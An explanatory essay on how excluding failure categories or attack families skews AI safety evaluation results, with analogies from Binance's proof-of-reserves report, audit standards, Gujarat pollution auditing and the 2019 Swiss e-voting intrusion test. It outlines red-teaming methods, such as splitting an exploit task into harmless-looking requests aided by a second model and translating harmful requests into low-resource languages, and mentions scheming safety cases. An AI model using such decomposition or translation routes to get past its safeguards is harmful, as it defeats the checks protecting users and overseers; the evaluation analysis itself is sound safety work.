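# Who should choose which failure categories an AI safety evaluation leaves out

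## What an evaluation leaves out and how that changes its result

An AI safety evaluation is usually a set of tests of whether an AI system does harm or could help someone do it. Testers might ask a chatbot for help with a poison, play the part of a suicidal user in a long conversation, or see whether the system can break into a copy of some software. They count how often the system fails.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes four steps in testing an AI model for dangerous abilities. Evaluators first list the ways the model could cause harm. They then design tasks that stand in for those harms, because it would be dangerous to have a model do something like build a real weapon. Next, they try to get the model to do the tasks. If it succeeds, the developer holds back the release or stops training until the risk has been dealt with. If the model does badly, the developer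 infers that it is safe to deploy, but that inference depends on the list of harms having no serious gaps. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to show that the list is complete enough for misuse by people. They are more doubtful about harm from AI systems acting on their own, which may notice routes to harm that humans miss.

### From test results to a safety claim

Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside assessors ran some of the others.

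Drawing a conclusion from a score takes a good deal of judgement. For the same card, Anthropic asked specialists to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic weighed this together with automated tests and a planning exercise, and concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. That conclusion is a safety claim, which is a statement about a system's safety that rests on evaluation results. Some safety claims are unfavourable. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability in the company's own safety framework.

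Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models at a given date and give arguments and evidence about how dangerous they are. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a series of numbered claims about the danger that models act against their developer's intentions. The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which is close to the assumption that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend.

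The scope of an evaluation is the set of failures, attacks, systems and conditions it covers. For example, one of Anthropic's tests of harmful requests covers single questions in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A failure category is a kind of harm or malfunction that testers treat as a group, such as help with illegal drugs. An attack family is a group of related ways of deliberately trying to make a system fail, such as splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. An exclusion is a failure category or attack family that someone deliberately leaves out of the scope, whether or not they disclose it. Testers also miss things because nobody thought of them, and readers of the results usually cannot tell these oversights from exclusions.

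### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on ten failure categories, with 1,000 prompts in each. In eight categories, it fails on 1% of the prompts, or 80 in total. In the other two, say emotional manipulation and advice on self-harm, it fails on 20%, or 400 in total. The overall failure rate is 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%.

Now the developer leaves out the two bad categories. The report shows 80 failures in 8,000 prompts, a rate of 1.0%, and the chatbot's failure rate in the worst reported category is 1% instead of 20%, even though the chatbot is the same and every published number is correct.

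| Scope (invented figures) | Prompts | Failures | Average | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories, 1,000 prompts each | 10,000 | 480 | 4.8% | 20% |
| Eight categories, without the two bad ones | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% | 1% |
| All ten, but only 100 prompts in each bad one | 8,200 | 120 | 1.5% | 20% |

The last row shows a milder version of the same effect. An overall rate is the sum of each category's failure rate multiplied by its share of the prompts. With equal shares, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. Whoever sets the shares can therefore get most of the reduction that dropping categories would give, while keeping every category. The worst-category figure would still show the problem if the developer reported it.

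Neither average is much use to a person who talks to this chatbot only about self-harm. That person faces the 20% rate.

Leaving out a failure category is more misleading when someone wants the system to fail. Suppose three families of attack have success rates (the share of attempts that work) of 2%, 5% and 60%. A report that covers only the first two can truthfully give an average of 3.5% and a maximum of 5%, and a reader will conclude that an attacker succeeds at most one time in twenty. But an attacker can use the third family and succeed three times in five, twelve times the highest published rate. Adding the third family to the average would still understate the risk, because the average over all three is only 22.3% with equal numbers of attempts. The risk from an attacker who can choose depends on the highest rate among all the families available to that attacker. The highest rate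 in an incomplete list can only equal that rate or fall below it, even before accounting for repeated attempts.

The word "available" matters here because few people can use an attack that needs a rare skill. Anthropic accounts for this when it grades jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Two of its four criteria are how easily an attacker could find the technique and how much human effort it takes to use.

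The Fable 5.1 card describes a test whose result depends on its scope. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model produce working attacks on software with known flaws. Using Fable 5.1 alone, it got none. In four sessions it got a working attack by breaking the task into harmless-looking requests and bringing in a second, weaker model. Anthropic argues that the second model supplied the critical steps and that weak models could probably do as much unaided, which may well be right. Still, the finding of "no working exploit" would not hold if the scope included attacks that use a second model, and readers can see this only because Anthropic described both cases.

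### Four omissions that look alike

When a reader finds no figure for some harm in a system card, there are four quite different things that may have happened.

A developer may never have tested for the failures that an evaluation leaves out. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) put 75 harmful requests from a standard English test set to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, so an English-only evaluation would have reported none. When Gaikwad used software to translate the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of the 375 answers were unsafe. The exact rates are uncertain because software also graded the answers and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Gaikwad's broader argument is that a more powerful automated attacker would not have helped, because an attacker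 working through a fixed list of harms cannot find harms missing from that list.

Alternatively, the developer may have tested for the harm and withheld the result. Sometimes the gap is visible. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". If the developer never mentions the result, outsiders can't tell whether the test was run.

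A third possibility is that the document reports the result only as part of an average. On single harmful requests, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer site, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of that drop to requests about illegal substances but gives no separate rate for them, so readers cannot tell how large the weakness is. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported a slightly lower overall rate, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

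Even a separate rate for a category can hide many failures if the test uses only one format. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.30%. In long conversations, where a simulated user pushed gradually, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60%, with a margin of error of 14 points. On the consumer site, with the standing instructions, that figure was 94%. The two tests use different grading rules, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of conversation length. Anthropic's card included both results, and the gap is large enough that the first alone would have given a badly wrong impression.

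Finally, the developer or researcher may have left the category out openly and explained why. Gaikwad did this with 25 further requests, which asked for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The model reproduced lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, only because it cannot write fluent Yoruba lyrics. The test was therefore measuring skill rather than safety. Because Gaikwad gave this reason, a reader who disagrees can point out the flaw in it.

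Some documents leave it unclear what they cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's written argument that its model was unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers. The reviewers found that the headline claim was very broad, but the argument seemed to deal only with severe harm from misalignment. They could not tell whether the safety case was meant to cover harm from honest mistakes or from a human misusing a scheming model.

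### Good reasons, and the other kind

No evaluation can cover everything, and there are respectable reasons for leaving something out.

An evaluation may leave out a category that does not apply to the system. Fable 5.1 produces only text, so it has no generated images to test for harm. An evaluation may also leave out a category because there is no valid way to measure the harm. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening of gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the resulting DNA would work in a living organism. Cost is another reason. For models that do not advance the state of the art, Anthropic may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because it considers them unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is sensible enough, but the developer is then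 predicting a result instead of measuring it.

Publishing can also be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, except where doing so would alert malicious actors to new ways of doing harm. Anthropic gave this reason for some of the redactions in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). It also cited commercial sensitivity, a reason that protects the developer. That reason can be legitimate, since companies have trade secrets, and Anthropic showed the full text to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

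A developer has a self-serving reason to leave out a category if the result would embarrass it, delay a release or oblige it to pay for more safeguards. Hardly any developer will admit to this motive, since it can cite cost or poor measurement instead. Those reasons may even be true, so a reader has to rely on indirect signs of the motive.

One question is whether the reason given fits the omission. Cost can explain why nobody ran a test, but not why the result of a finished test went unpublished. Danger can justify withholding a recipe or a working attack, but it much less often justifies withholding a failure rate. Publishing only an average is even harder to excuse, since the developer usually already has the separate rates behind it. The best defence is that small samples make those rates unreliable. Gaikwad had small samples and pooled the five languages for the main comparison, but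 also printed each language's figures with their margins of error.

An exclusion deserves more trust if the developer announced it before seeing the results than if it appears just after a bad score. When Anthropic announced that it would drop the DNA test, it still published the latest result. That result was not alarming, because the model met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all ten. Anthropic had also expressed doubts about the test in earlier cards. A reader can ask whether the developer applies the same standard to tests on which it does well, and whether it replaces what it removes.

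An evaluation that covers less should also claim less. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model reliable in other settings. When the public cannot see some of the material, it helps if an outsider has seen it and may speak about it. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything that Anthropic had redacted.

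Checking published numbers for accuracy does not reveal missing categories. An accurate entry passes the checks in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for putting published evaluation results into one format, even if it omits the most important information. To notice a missing category, a reader needs a second list to compare against, such as the developer's previous card or a rival's. Gaikwad proposes that every test set should come with a statement of which languages, jurisdictions and uses it does and does not represent, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a related proposal, the audit card.

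### Who could choose

In *Assessing AI*, a study for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) judges an assessment's independence partly by who controls which systems it includes, what questions the assessors may ask, and how much of the findings is made public. Different parties can hold these powers. For example, a company might let an assessor ask anything about one model but exclude another model entirely.

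The developer can set the scope. It knows the system best and has the fullest access, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside assessor can set it, freely or within limits agreed with the developer. A standards body, an organisation that writes common technical rules for an industry, can publish a fixed test set so every developer faces the same categories, questions or scenarios. A regulator can impose a scope by law or official guidance.

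The scopes that regulators set also have gaps. From 1977 to 1993, as Gaikwad recounts, the US Food and Drug Administration excluded women who could become pregnant from most early drug trials. The agency intended the rule as protection, but it meant that for sixteen years the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men.

Several parties can also share the choice. Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, the developer would write down and defend its assumptions, including that it has considered every relevant threat. Independent experts would review the defence, and if they found it inadequate, regulation could stop development.

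## How Binance decided what its accountants would check

Auditors of company accounts dealt with incomplete checks long before anyone evaluated AI models, and they follow written rules for such checks. The rules are strict for a full audit, but a company can also hire accountants for a narrower job and help decide what they check. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance did this in late 2022.

A crypto exchange holds coins for its customers, who have to trust that the coins are there. In November 2022 FTX, a large exchange, went bankrupt with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Other exchanges then came under pressure to prove they were sound, as CoinDesk reported in *Auditing Firm Mazars Pauses Proof-of-Reserves Work for Crypto Clients* (2022). Several published "proof-of-reserves" reports, which are meant to show that an exchange holds the coins it owes. Binance got its report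 from the South African branch of Mazars, an international accounting firm.

### Ten agreed steps

Mazars' *Proof of Reserve ("POR") Report* (2022) came from an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the accountant and the client agree on a list of steps. The accountant carries them out and reports the findings from each, without giving an opinion on the whole. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standard for such work, notes that regulators, funding bodies and creditors often ask for these reports. A lender that asks for a few figures in a loan application to be confirmed, for example, knows which figures it asked about and why. Binance's customers did not help choose the ten steps that Mazars and Binance agreed on, although Mazars wrote that the report existed solely to give customers and prospective customers "additional transparency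 and reassurance".

Mazars said it took no position on whether the steps were the right ones and left that judgement to Binance's management. It also said that no independence requirements applied to the job, and that further steps might have revealed other matters.

The scope covered bitcoin and two "wrapped" versions of it, which are tokens that represent bitcoin on other blockchains. Mazars compared how much of these Binance held with how much it owed customers at 23:59:59 UTC on 22 November 2022. The scope excluded all other coins, Binance's cash, and its debts to anyone other than customers. Mazars also did not assess Binance's internal controls, the routines a company uses to prevent and catch errors and theft.

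Even within this scope, some checks were stronger than others. Binance supplied a list of its blockchain addresses, and Mazars looked up the balances on the public ledgers. To confirm that Binance controlled an address, Mazars could tell Binance to move a set amount from it at a set time, which only someone with the private key can do. For some busy wallets on two of the blockchains, Mazars checked only that public websites had labelled the addresses as Binance's. According to a footnote, those websites add labels on request, after a review that does not look at who holds the keys. To check the amount owed to customers, Mazars watched Binance's staff extract the figures from the company's database and relied on management to explain the query settings.

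### From 97% to 101%

Mazars gave two figures for how well Binance's bitcoin holdings covered what it owed. The number of coins held is the same in both.

| How to count what Binance owed | Bitcoin held | Bitcoin owed | Held ÷ owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customer balances in bitcoin | 582,486 | 597,602 | 97.5% |
| The same, minus bitcoin lent to customers | 582,486 | 575,742 | 101.2% |

The difference between the two rows is about 21,860 bitcoin that Binance had lent out. Suppose two customers deposit one bitcoin each, and the exchange lends one of them to a third customer, who pledges other tokens as security. The exchange now holds one bitcoin and owes two, so its holdings cover 50% of what it owes. If it subtracts the bitcoin that the borrower owes it, it owes a net one bitcoin, and its holdings cover 100%.

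This is not improper. Banks count secured loans as assets, and Binance commented in the report that its loans were always backed by more than enough security and used only the coins of customers whose terms allowed it. But the higher figure depends on that security. If both depositors want their bitcoin back at once, the exchange has to recover the loan or sell the pledged tokens, perhaps during a crash.

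The pledged tokens were "out-of-scope assets", meaning anything other than bitcoin and its wrapped versions. In the last of the ten steps, Mazars obtained a list from Binance's management comparing the dollar value of the loans with that of the collateral. The published finding gives no totals and names no tokens, and none of the steps had Mazars look up the out-of-scope tokens on a blockchain. Forkast's *Some 97% of Binance's liabilities collateralized by Bitcoin, wrapped Bitcoin* pointed out how little the report disclosed about them. Binance therefore kept these assets out of the main check but relied on them for the better result.

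The report's definition of "collateralized" also helped Binance. At the start of the report, Mazars defined the term as holding at least the net amount owed. Binance held 101% of that amount and so passed, but it would have fallen about 15,100 bitcoin short under a definition based on all customer balances.

### How people read the report

The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) reported on the day of publication that Mazars had "concluded" that the reserves were fully collateralized. The Wall Street Journal, however, put the shortfall at about $245 million, according to Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin*. A Binance spokesperson replied on Twitter that the 3% gap came from the loans, and that without them the reserves would be 101% collateralized.

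Jesse Powell, a co-founder of the rival exchange Kraken, objected that Binance seemed to be "proving collateral rather than proving reserves". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the table above supports his objection. TechCabal reported that John Reed Stark, a former head of internet enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the report a "red flag" because it gave no opinion and did not address internal controls. An accounting professor told CoinDesk that it was "worthless", according to Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023). That seems too harsh, since Mazars confirmed on public ledgers that several hundred thousand bitcoin were at the addresses Binance had listed.

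None of these objections depended on a wrong number. The critics could make them because Mazars had printed both ratios, the ten steps and the disclaimers. That was enough for specialists, but much of it didn't reach other readers, and two months later Fortune was still calling the exercise an audit.

On 16 December, nine days after the report's date, Binance announced that Mazars was pausing its work for crypto clients. Mazars told CoinDesk that the pause covered only proof-of-reserves reports, and that it was worried about how the public understood them. Mazars also removed its reports on Binance and another exchange, KuCoin, from its website. Blockworks reported that Binance then relied on a system that let customers verify its reserves themselves. In February 2023, Binance said that a full audit would be delayed. Its customers then had less outside checking than in early December.

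In March 2023, investor-advocate staff at the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), warned investors in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* that such reports are not audits and give no meaningful assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the staff wrote, the crypto company's management determines the procedures and can decide whether to publish the results. The staff added that these reports probably do not cover what the company owes, which is only partly true of Binance's report, because Mazars counted the bitcoin owed to customers. They also warned that an exchange could borrow coins just before the count and return them afterwards without readers ever knowing, a concern that fits Binance's report better. The SEC has also cautioned investors against treating such reports as a substitute for an audit.

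### What happens when a client limits a full audit

In a full audit, the auditor decides which procedures are necessary. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* covers when an auditor must depart from a clean opinion. It requires the auditor to ask management to lift any limit it has put on the audit's scope once the auditor sees that the limit is likely to prevent a clean opinion. If management refuses, the auditor normally has to tell the people who oversee the company, such as its board, and look for another way to get the evidence.

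If the auditor can't get the evidence another way, the outcome depends on how much the missing evidence could matter. An error is "material" if it could affect decisions made by people who use the accounts. It is "pervasive" if, for example, it runs through many parts of the accounts or affects a large share of them. If the undetected errors could be material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the matter. If they could be both, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise decline to give an opinion. An auditor who does report must explain why the evidence was missing.

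The standard also bars an auditor who declines to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole from giving, in the same report, a clean opinion on one part of them under the same accounting rules. If Binance had hired Mazars to audit its full accounts and then let it see only the bitcoin, the missing part would almost certainly have counted as pervasive. Mazars could not then have declined an opinion on the company and given a clean one on the bitcoin in the same report. An auditor can give an opinion on a single item as a separate job, but a different standard governs that work.

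Similarly, under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, American auditors may have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one if the scope of their work is restricted, including by the client. The Irish regulator IAASA recently reissued the international rule, with this part intact, as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

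Management can still limit an audit, but the auditor will then give a worse opinion, in a form that investors and lenders recognise. Binance broke no rule of this kind, because it had bought an agreed-upon procedures report, not an audit. A customer who mistakes such a report for an audit will assume a protection that it doesn't provide.

### An exclusion that the rules allow

American regulators do let companies leave a newly acquired business out of an annual assessment of their financial controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. A company that buys another business late in the year may have little time to examine the new business's controls. In *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007),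 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that they would not object if management left the new business out of that year's assessment.

Management may leave out a newly purchased business only if it names the business and indicates how significant it is to the company's accounts. The exclusion may last no more than a year after the purchase and apply to no more than one annual report. Investors therefore know what is missing, roughly how big it is and when the exclusion will end, whereas Binance's customers knew only what was missing.

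Companies use the exclusion quite often. Audit Analytics' *How to Predict Which Acquisitions Will Fail and Generate Negative Stock Returns* reports it in about 390 of roughly 3,700 audited reports on internal controls for the 2017 financial year. The exclusion can leave out a very large part of a company. The flower company FTD bought a business called Provide Commerce for $430 million on 31 December 2014, the last day of its financial year. FTD had a good reason to leave out the new business's controls, since it could hardly have assessed them that day. But Provide Commerce made up 52% of the combined company's assets, and Provide Commerce's auditor had found serious weaknesses in its controls the year before. FTD disclosed all this. It later wrote off $169 million of the purchase and corrected its accounts for 2014, 2015 and most of 2016, though that correction concerned cross-border taxes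 and may have been unrelated to the excluded controls.

Carnes, Christensen and Lamoreaux (2019) found in *Investor Demand for Internal Control Audits of Large U.S. Companies* that companies that left an acquisition out were more likely to restate, or correct, their published accounts later. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Investors Still Want Sarbanes-Oxley* (2019), the sample was 1,803 acquisitions by 925 companies, which used the exclusion in 35% of cases. On the day a company revealed the exclusion, its share return was up to 0.44 percentage points lower than at companies that had included the acquisition, depending on the method. The reaction was stronger when the acquired business was larger.

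Kravet, McVay and Weber (2018), in *Costs and benefits of internal control audits*, also found more restatements, as well as more write-offs. They found that managers used the exclusion more often when an assessment would cost more, such as when the acquisition was large or came late in the year. They found only modest evidence that managers were hiding bad deals.

It is hard to tell from this whether the missing assessment caused the later errors, because a large, hurried acquisition gives managers a good reason to postpone the assessment and could also lead to accounting errors by itself. Kravet and colleagues read their results as consistent with assessments helping companies find and fix problems early. That is plausible but unproven, since the companies chose for themselves whether to postpone. The cause matters less to a reader of the accounts, because the exclusion was a sign of later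 errors even though most managers seem to have had an honest reason for it.

Board members' expertise may also matter. Sterin (2020), in *The Influence of Audit Committee Expertise on Firms’ Internal Controls*, found that companies were less likely to use the exclusion if the board members who oversaw the accounts had more legal expertise and industry knowledge.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

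None of these studies could randomly assign companies to different arrangements. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did, although it varied the auditor's position. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator. Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, much as AI developers often do with outside assessors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

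The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and put them under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. In the first year, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

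Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures for this pollutant were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, which would leave them at roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from having better auditors.

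The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest factories cut their water pollution. The fall in air pollution and the rise in the share of readings within the limit were both too small to distinguish from chance. Part of this drop in average emissions depends on a few factories under the old rules with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped these readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

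Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

The Gujarat experiment varied who assigned, paid and checked the auditors, while regulation fixed the pollutants and the report format for both groups. Under the old rules, the factories chose and paid their auditors, who gave false readings even though an authority had set the scope. The Binance case was nearly the reverse, because the client had a say in the scope and nobody showed that the accountants had reported a false figure.

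The fixed list made the cheating detectable, because the engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same points in the factory and compare the results. But factories in both groups still knew the date of each audit visit in advance, so they could switch on their filters or run their boilers more gently for the day.

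## How the Swiss e-voting hacking test ruled some attacks out of bounds

Like Binance's accountants, people who test computer security work from an agreed list. In a penetration test, an organisation hires or invites people to try to break into its systems so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. The testers follow rules of engagement, which list the systems they may attack, the methods they may use and what they must do if they get in.

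There are good reasons for such a list. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, so testers need the owner's permission, which can cover only systems the owner controls. A test on a system in daily use could crash it or expose customers' data. Testers also charge for their time, so a client with a small budget will usually have them test where it expects the worst problems.

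In 2019, Switzerland invited hackers from around the world to attack an internet voting system, but it ruled some kinds of attack out of bounds. Criminals don't follow such rules, so even if every permitted attack failed, the test would show very little about whether the excluded ones would work.

### The terms of the test

Some of Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, had been trying out internet voting since 2004. By early 2019 the state-owned postal company, Swiss Post, had a new system, with software from the company Scytl, that it hoped cantons could offer to all their voters. The federal government and the cantons had decided in 2017 that any such system must first go through a public intrusion test, a penetration test that anyone may join.

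The authorities set the terms in October 2018. The Federal Chancellery, the government office that oversees voting, published them in a two-page document called *Vote électronique*. The test had to last at least four weeks, and participants could try to change votes, read them or get around the protections. They would send their reports to a contractor chosen by the authorities. Swiss Post could make participants accept a code of conduct. Its consent protected them from prosecution as long as they avoided the excluded attacks.

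The organisers gave their reasons for the main exclusions in a fact sheet, *Test public d'intrusion* (2019), and on the Federal Chancellery's question-and-answer page, *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*.

| Excluded from the test | The organisers' reasons |
|---|---|
| Flooding the system with traffic so that voters cannot reach it (denial of service) | This threat is well known and not special to voting. Voters could still vote by post or in person. An attack would have interrupted the test for everyone. |
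| Attacks on voters' own computers and phones | These are illegal. If two participants agreed to stage one, the organisers could not tell whether it was genuine. |
| Deceiving voters or staff with false messages (social engineering) | Everyone knew about the test and would be on guard, so the result would be unrealistic. |
| The cantons' own computers | These are guarded and cut off from all networks, so testing them from a distance would reveal little. |
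| Printing companies and other Swiss Post services | They were not taking part. |

Most of these reasons are convincing, and the organisers published them by the first day of the test, before they knew any results. The Chancellery also admitted that some of the forbidden attacks carried a "relevant risk", but argued that there were better ways to control it. That argument is good as long as somebody uses those other ways.

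The rules were unclear in places. According to the Chancellery's question-and-answer page, Swiss Post simply paid nothing for attacks on voters' devices or for deception. The steering committee's final report, published by the Chancellery as *Vote électronique* (2019), lists both among the excluded attacks. The difference matters because participants who made an excluded attack lost their protection from prosecution.

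The authorities also excluded from the test any tampering that voters could detect themselves. Each voter received a sheet by post with a different secret code for every possible answer. After voting online, the voter saw the code for the answer the system had received and compared it with the sheet. If a virus had changed a yes to a no, the codes would not match. The organisers relied on this check to protect voters with infected devices, but they let participants try to defeat the check itself.

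### Four weeks of attacks

The test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. According to the final report, 3,186 people registered, 1,090 people or teams logged in to the test's website, and 822 people asked for voting cards. Eighty people sent in 173 reports. SCRT, the security company the authorities hired to judge the reports, accepted 16, all in the least serious category, departures from good practice.

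Nobody got into the system, changed a vote or found out how someone had voted. Swiss Post had 150,000 francs for rewards and would have paid up to 50,000 for a single report, but it paid out only 2,000 in total.

Swiss Post's later summary makes these figures sound more impressive. The company writes on its page *Publications and source code* that around 3,200 international IT experts made targeted attacks on the system. About that many people registered, but only about a third as many people or teams logged in. According to the final report, some participants were probably interested citizens rather than experts. Swiss Post adds that attempts to overload the system failed, so some people seem to have ignored the ban on denial-of-service attacks.

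On the first day, the organisers warned in a fact sheet that a public intrusion test can only reveal unknown weaknesses, not show that e-voting is secure.

### Proofs that could be false

Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish the system's source code, and the company did so on 7 February. But according to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*, anyone who found a flaw by reading the code had to report it separately, because the intrusion test did not accept such reports.

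On 12 March, halfway through the test, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described such a flaw. The paper examined how the system keeps votes secret while it counts them. Several servers take turns shuffling the encrypted votes and disguising them again, so that nobody can match a vote to a voter. A server could cheat by swapping some votes for others during the shuffle.

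To prevent this, each server must produce a mathematical proof that the votes it puts out are the ones it took in. Auditors then check the proofs with software. Suppose 520 people vote yes and 480 vote no, and a dishonest server changes the result to 480 yes and 520 no. That server should be practically unable to produce a proof that passes.

Lewis and colleagues showed that a dishonest server could produce false proofs that the software accepted, and they published examples. The proofs are reliable only if nobody knows certain secret values, and the software gave auditors no way to confirm that nobody knew them.

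To exploit this flaw, a cheat would have to control one of the servers. That requirement was little reassurance, because the proofs existed to protect an election from the people who run the servers. One of the researchers' two examples also required information leaked from voters' devices, and the other worked only if officials had set up the election in a particular way. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw deliberately. Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences found the same flaw independently.

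On 25 March, the day after the test ended, *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described a second flaw, in the proof that a server has decrypted the votes correctly. A dishonest server could turn chosen votes into nonsense that nobody would count. Auditors would probably notice the strange votes, but the official check would still pass. Swiss Post had not yet confirmed the finding.

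Haines, Lewis and colleagues later reported, in a longer paper with the same title, that the paper codes had weaknesses too. A tampered device could submit a nonsense vote and still show the voter the expected code. This undermined the organisers' assumption that the codes would protect people with infected devices. Participants in the intrusion test were allowed to look for ways around the codes, but none of the 16 accepted reports described one.

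### Why a clean test could not rule this out

In a statement carried by IPC's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019), Swiss Post correctly said that the first flaw did not by itself let anyone into the voting system. This also shows how little the intrusion test could reveal about the proofs. The test checked whether outsiders could get in over the internet, whereas the proofs were there in case an attacker had already got in or an insider was dishonest.

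Participants had hardly any chance to imitate an insider. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 'minor' vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* quotes SCRT as calling the opportunity to attack votes on the servers "very limited", because participants could not reach the back-end, the machines behind the public website. A longer test with more hackers would have had the same limitation. If someone did use a false proof, it would also raise no alarm, because it would pass the check.

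The examinations to certify the system had not found the flaws either. Scytl had also produced a formal mathematical argument that the system was secure, but Lewis and colleagues found that it assumed the shuffle worked properly. They saw no mistake in the reasoning that followed from this assumption.

Swiss Post published early figures for both kinds of report.

| | Intrusion test | Source code |
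|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 173 | 84 |
| Reports accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical flaws | 0 | 3 |

In their final report, the authorities called the large turnout of skilled participants a success. They placed the three major flaws outside the test because nobody had found them by attacking the system, yet they called the reports about those flaws the most useful of all. They wanted to look into rewarding people for studying the code in future, and said they should learn from the many complaints about the scope.

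The intrusion test may have helped indirectly, since the authorities thought its publicity had probably led more people to read the code. Haines and colleagues credited the law, which let anyone examine the code and publish what they found.

Swiss Post had tried to attach conditions to this right. Anyone who obtained the code officially had to agree to wait 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about a flaw before publishing it. Critics complained that the conditions were stricter than the law allowed, and the Chancellery asked Swiss Post to revise them. Lewis, Pereira and Teague, who made the most important findings of the exercise, never signed up, so they had accepted neither the test's scope nor the company's conditions for reading the code. They worked from a copy circulating online, although they coordinated their announcements with Swiss Post and the Chancellery.

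### The authorities take over the examinations

One of the flaws also affected Swiss Post's older system, which four cantons had been using. As a result, that system was unavailable for the national vote on 19 May, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. The Chancellery ordered an independent review of the system and hired some of the critics to help, including Teague, Pereira and Haenni.

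Swiss Post withdrew its system in mid-2019. The canton of Geneva withdrew the only other system at about the same time, though it had already announced in November 2018 that it would stop. This left Switzerland with no internet voting. In June 2019 the federal government shelved its plan to make internet voting a standard option alongside postal voting and polling stations, and told the Chancellery to redesign the trials.

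The new rules took effect in July 2022. In its explanation of them, *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, the Chancellery admitted that the earlier examinations had not been effective. Under the old rules, the cantons were responsible for getting a system certified and could let the system's operator hire the examiners. The Chancellery now hires most of the examiners itself, and they must be independent of whoever they examine.

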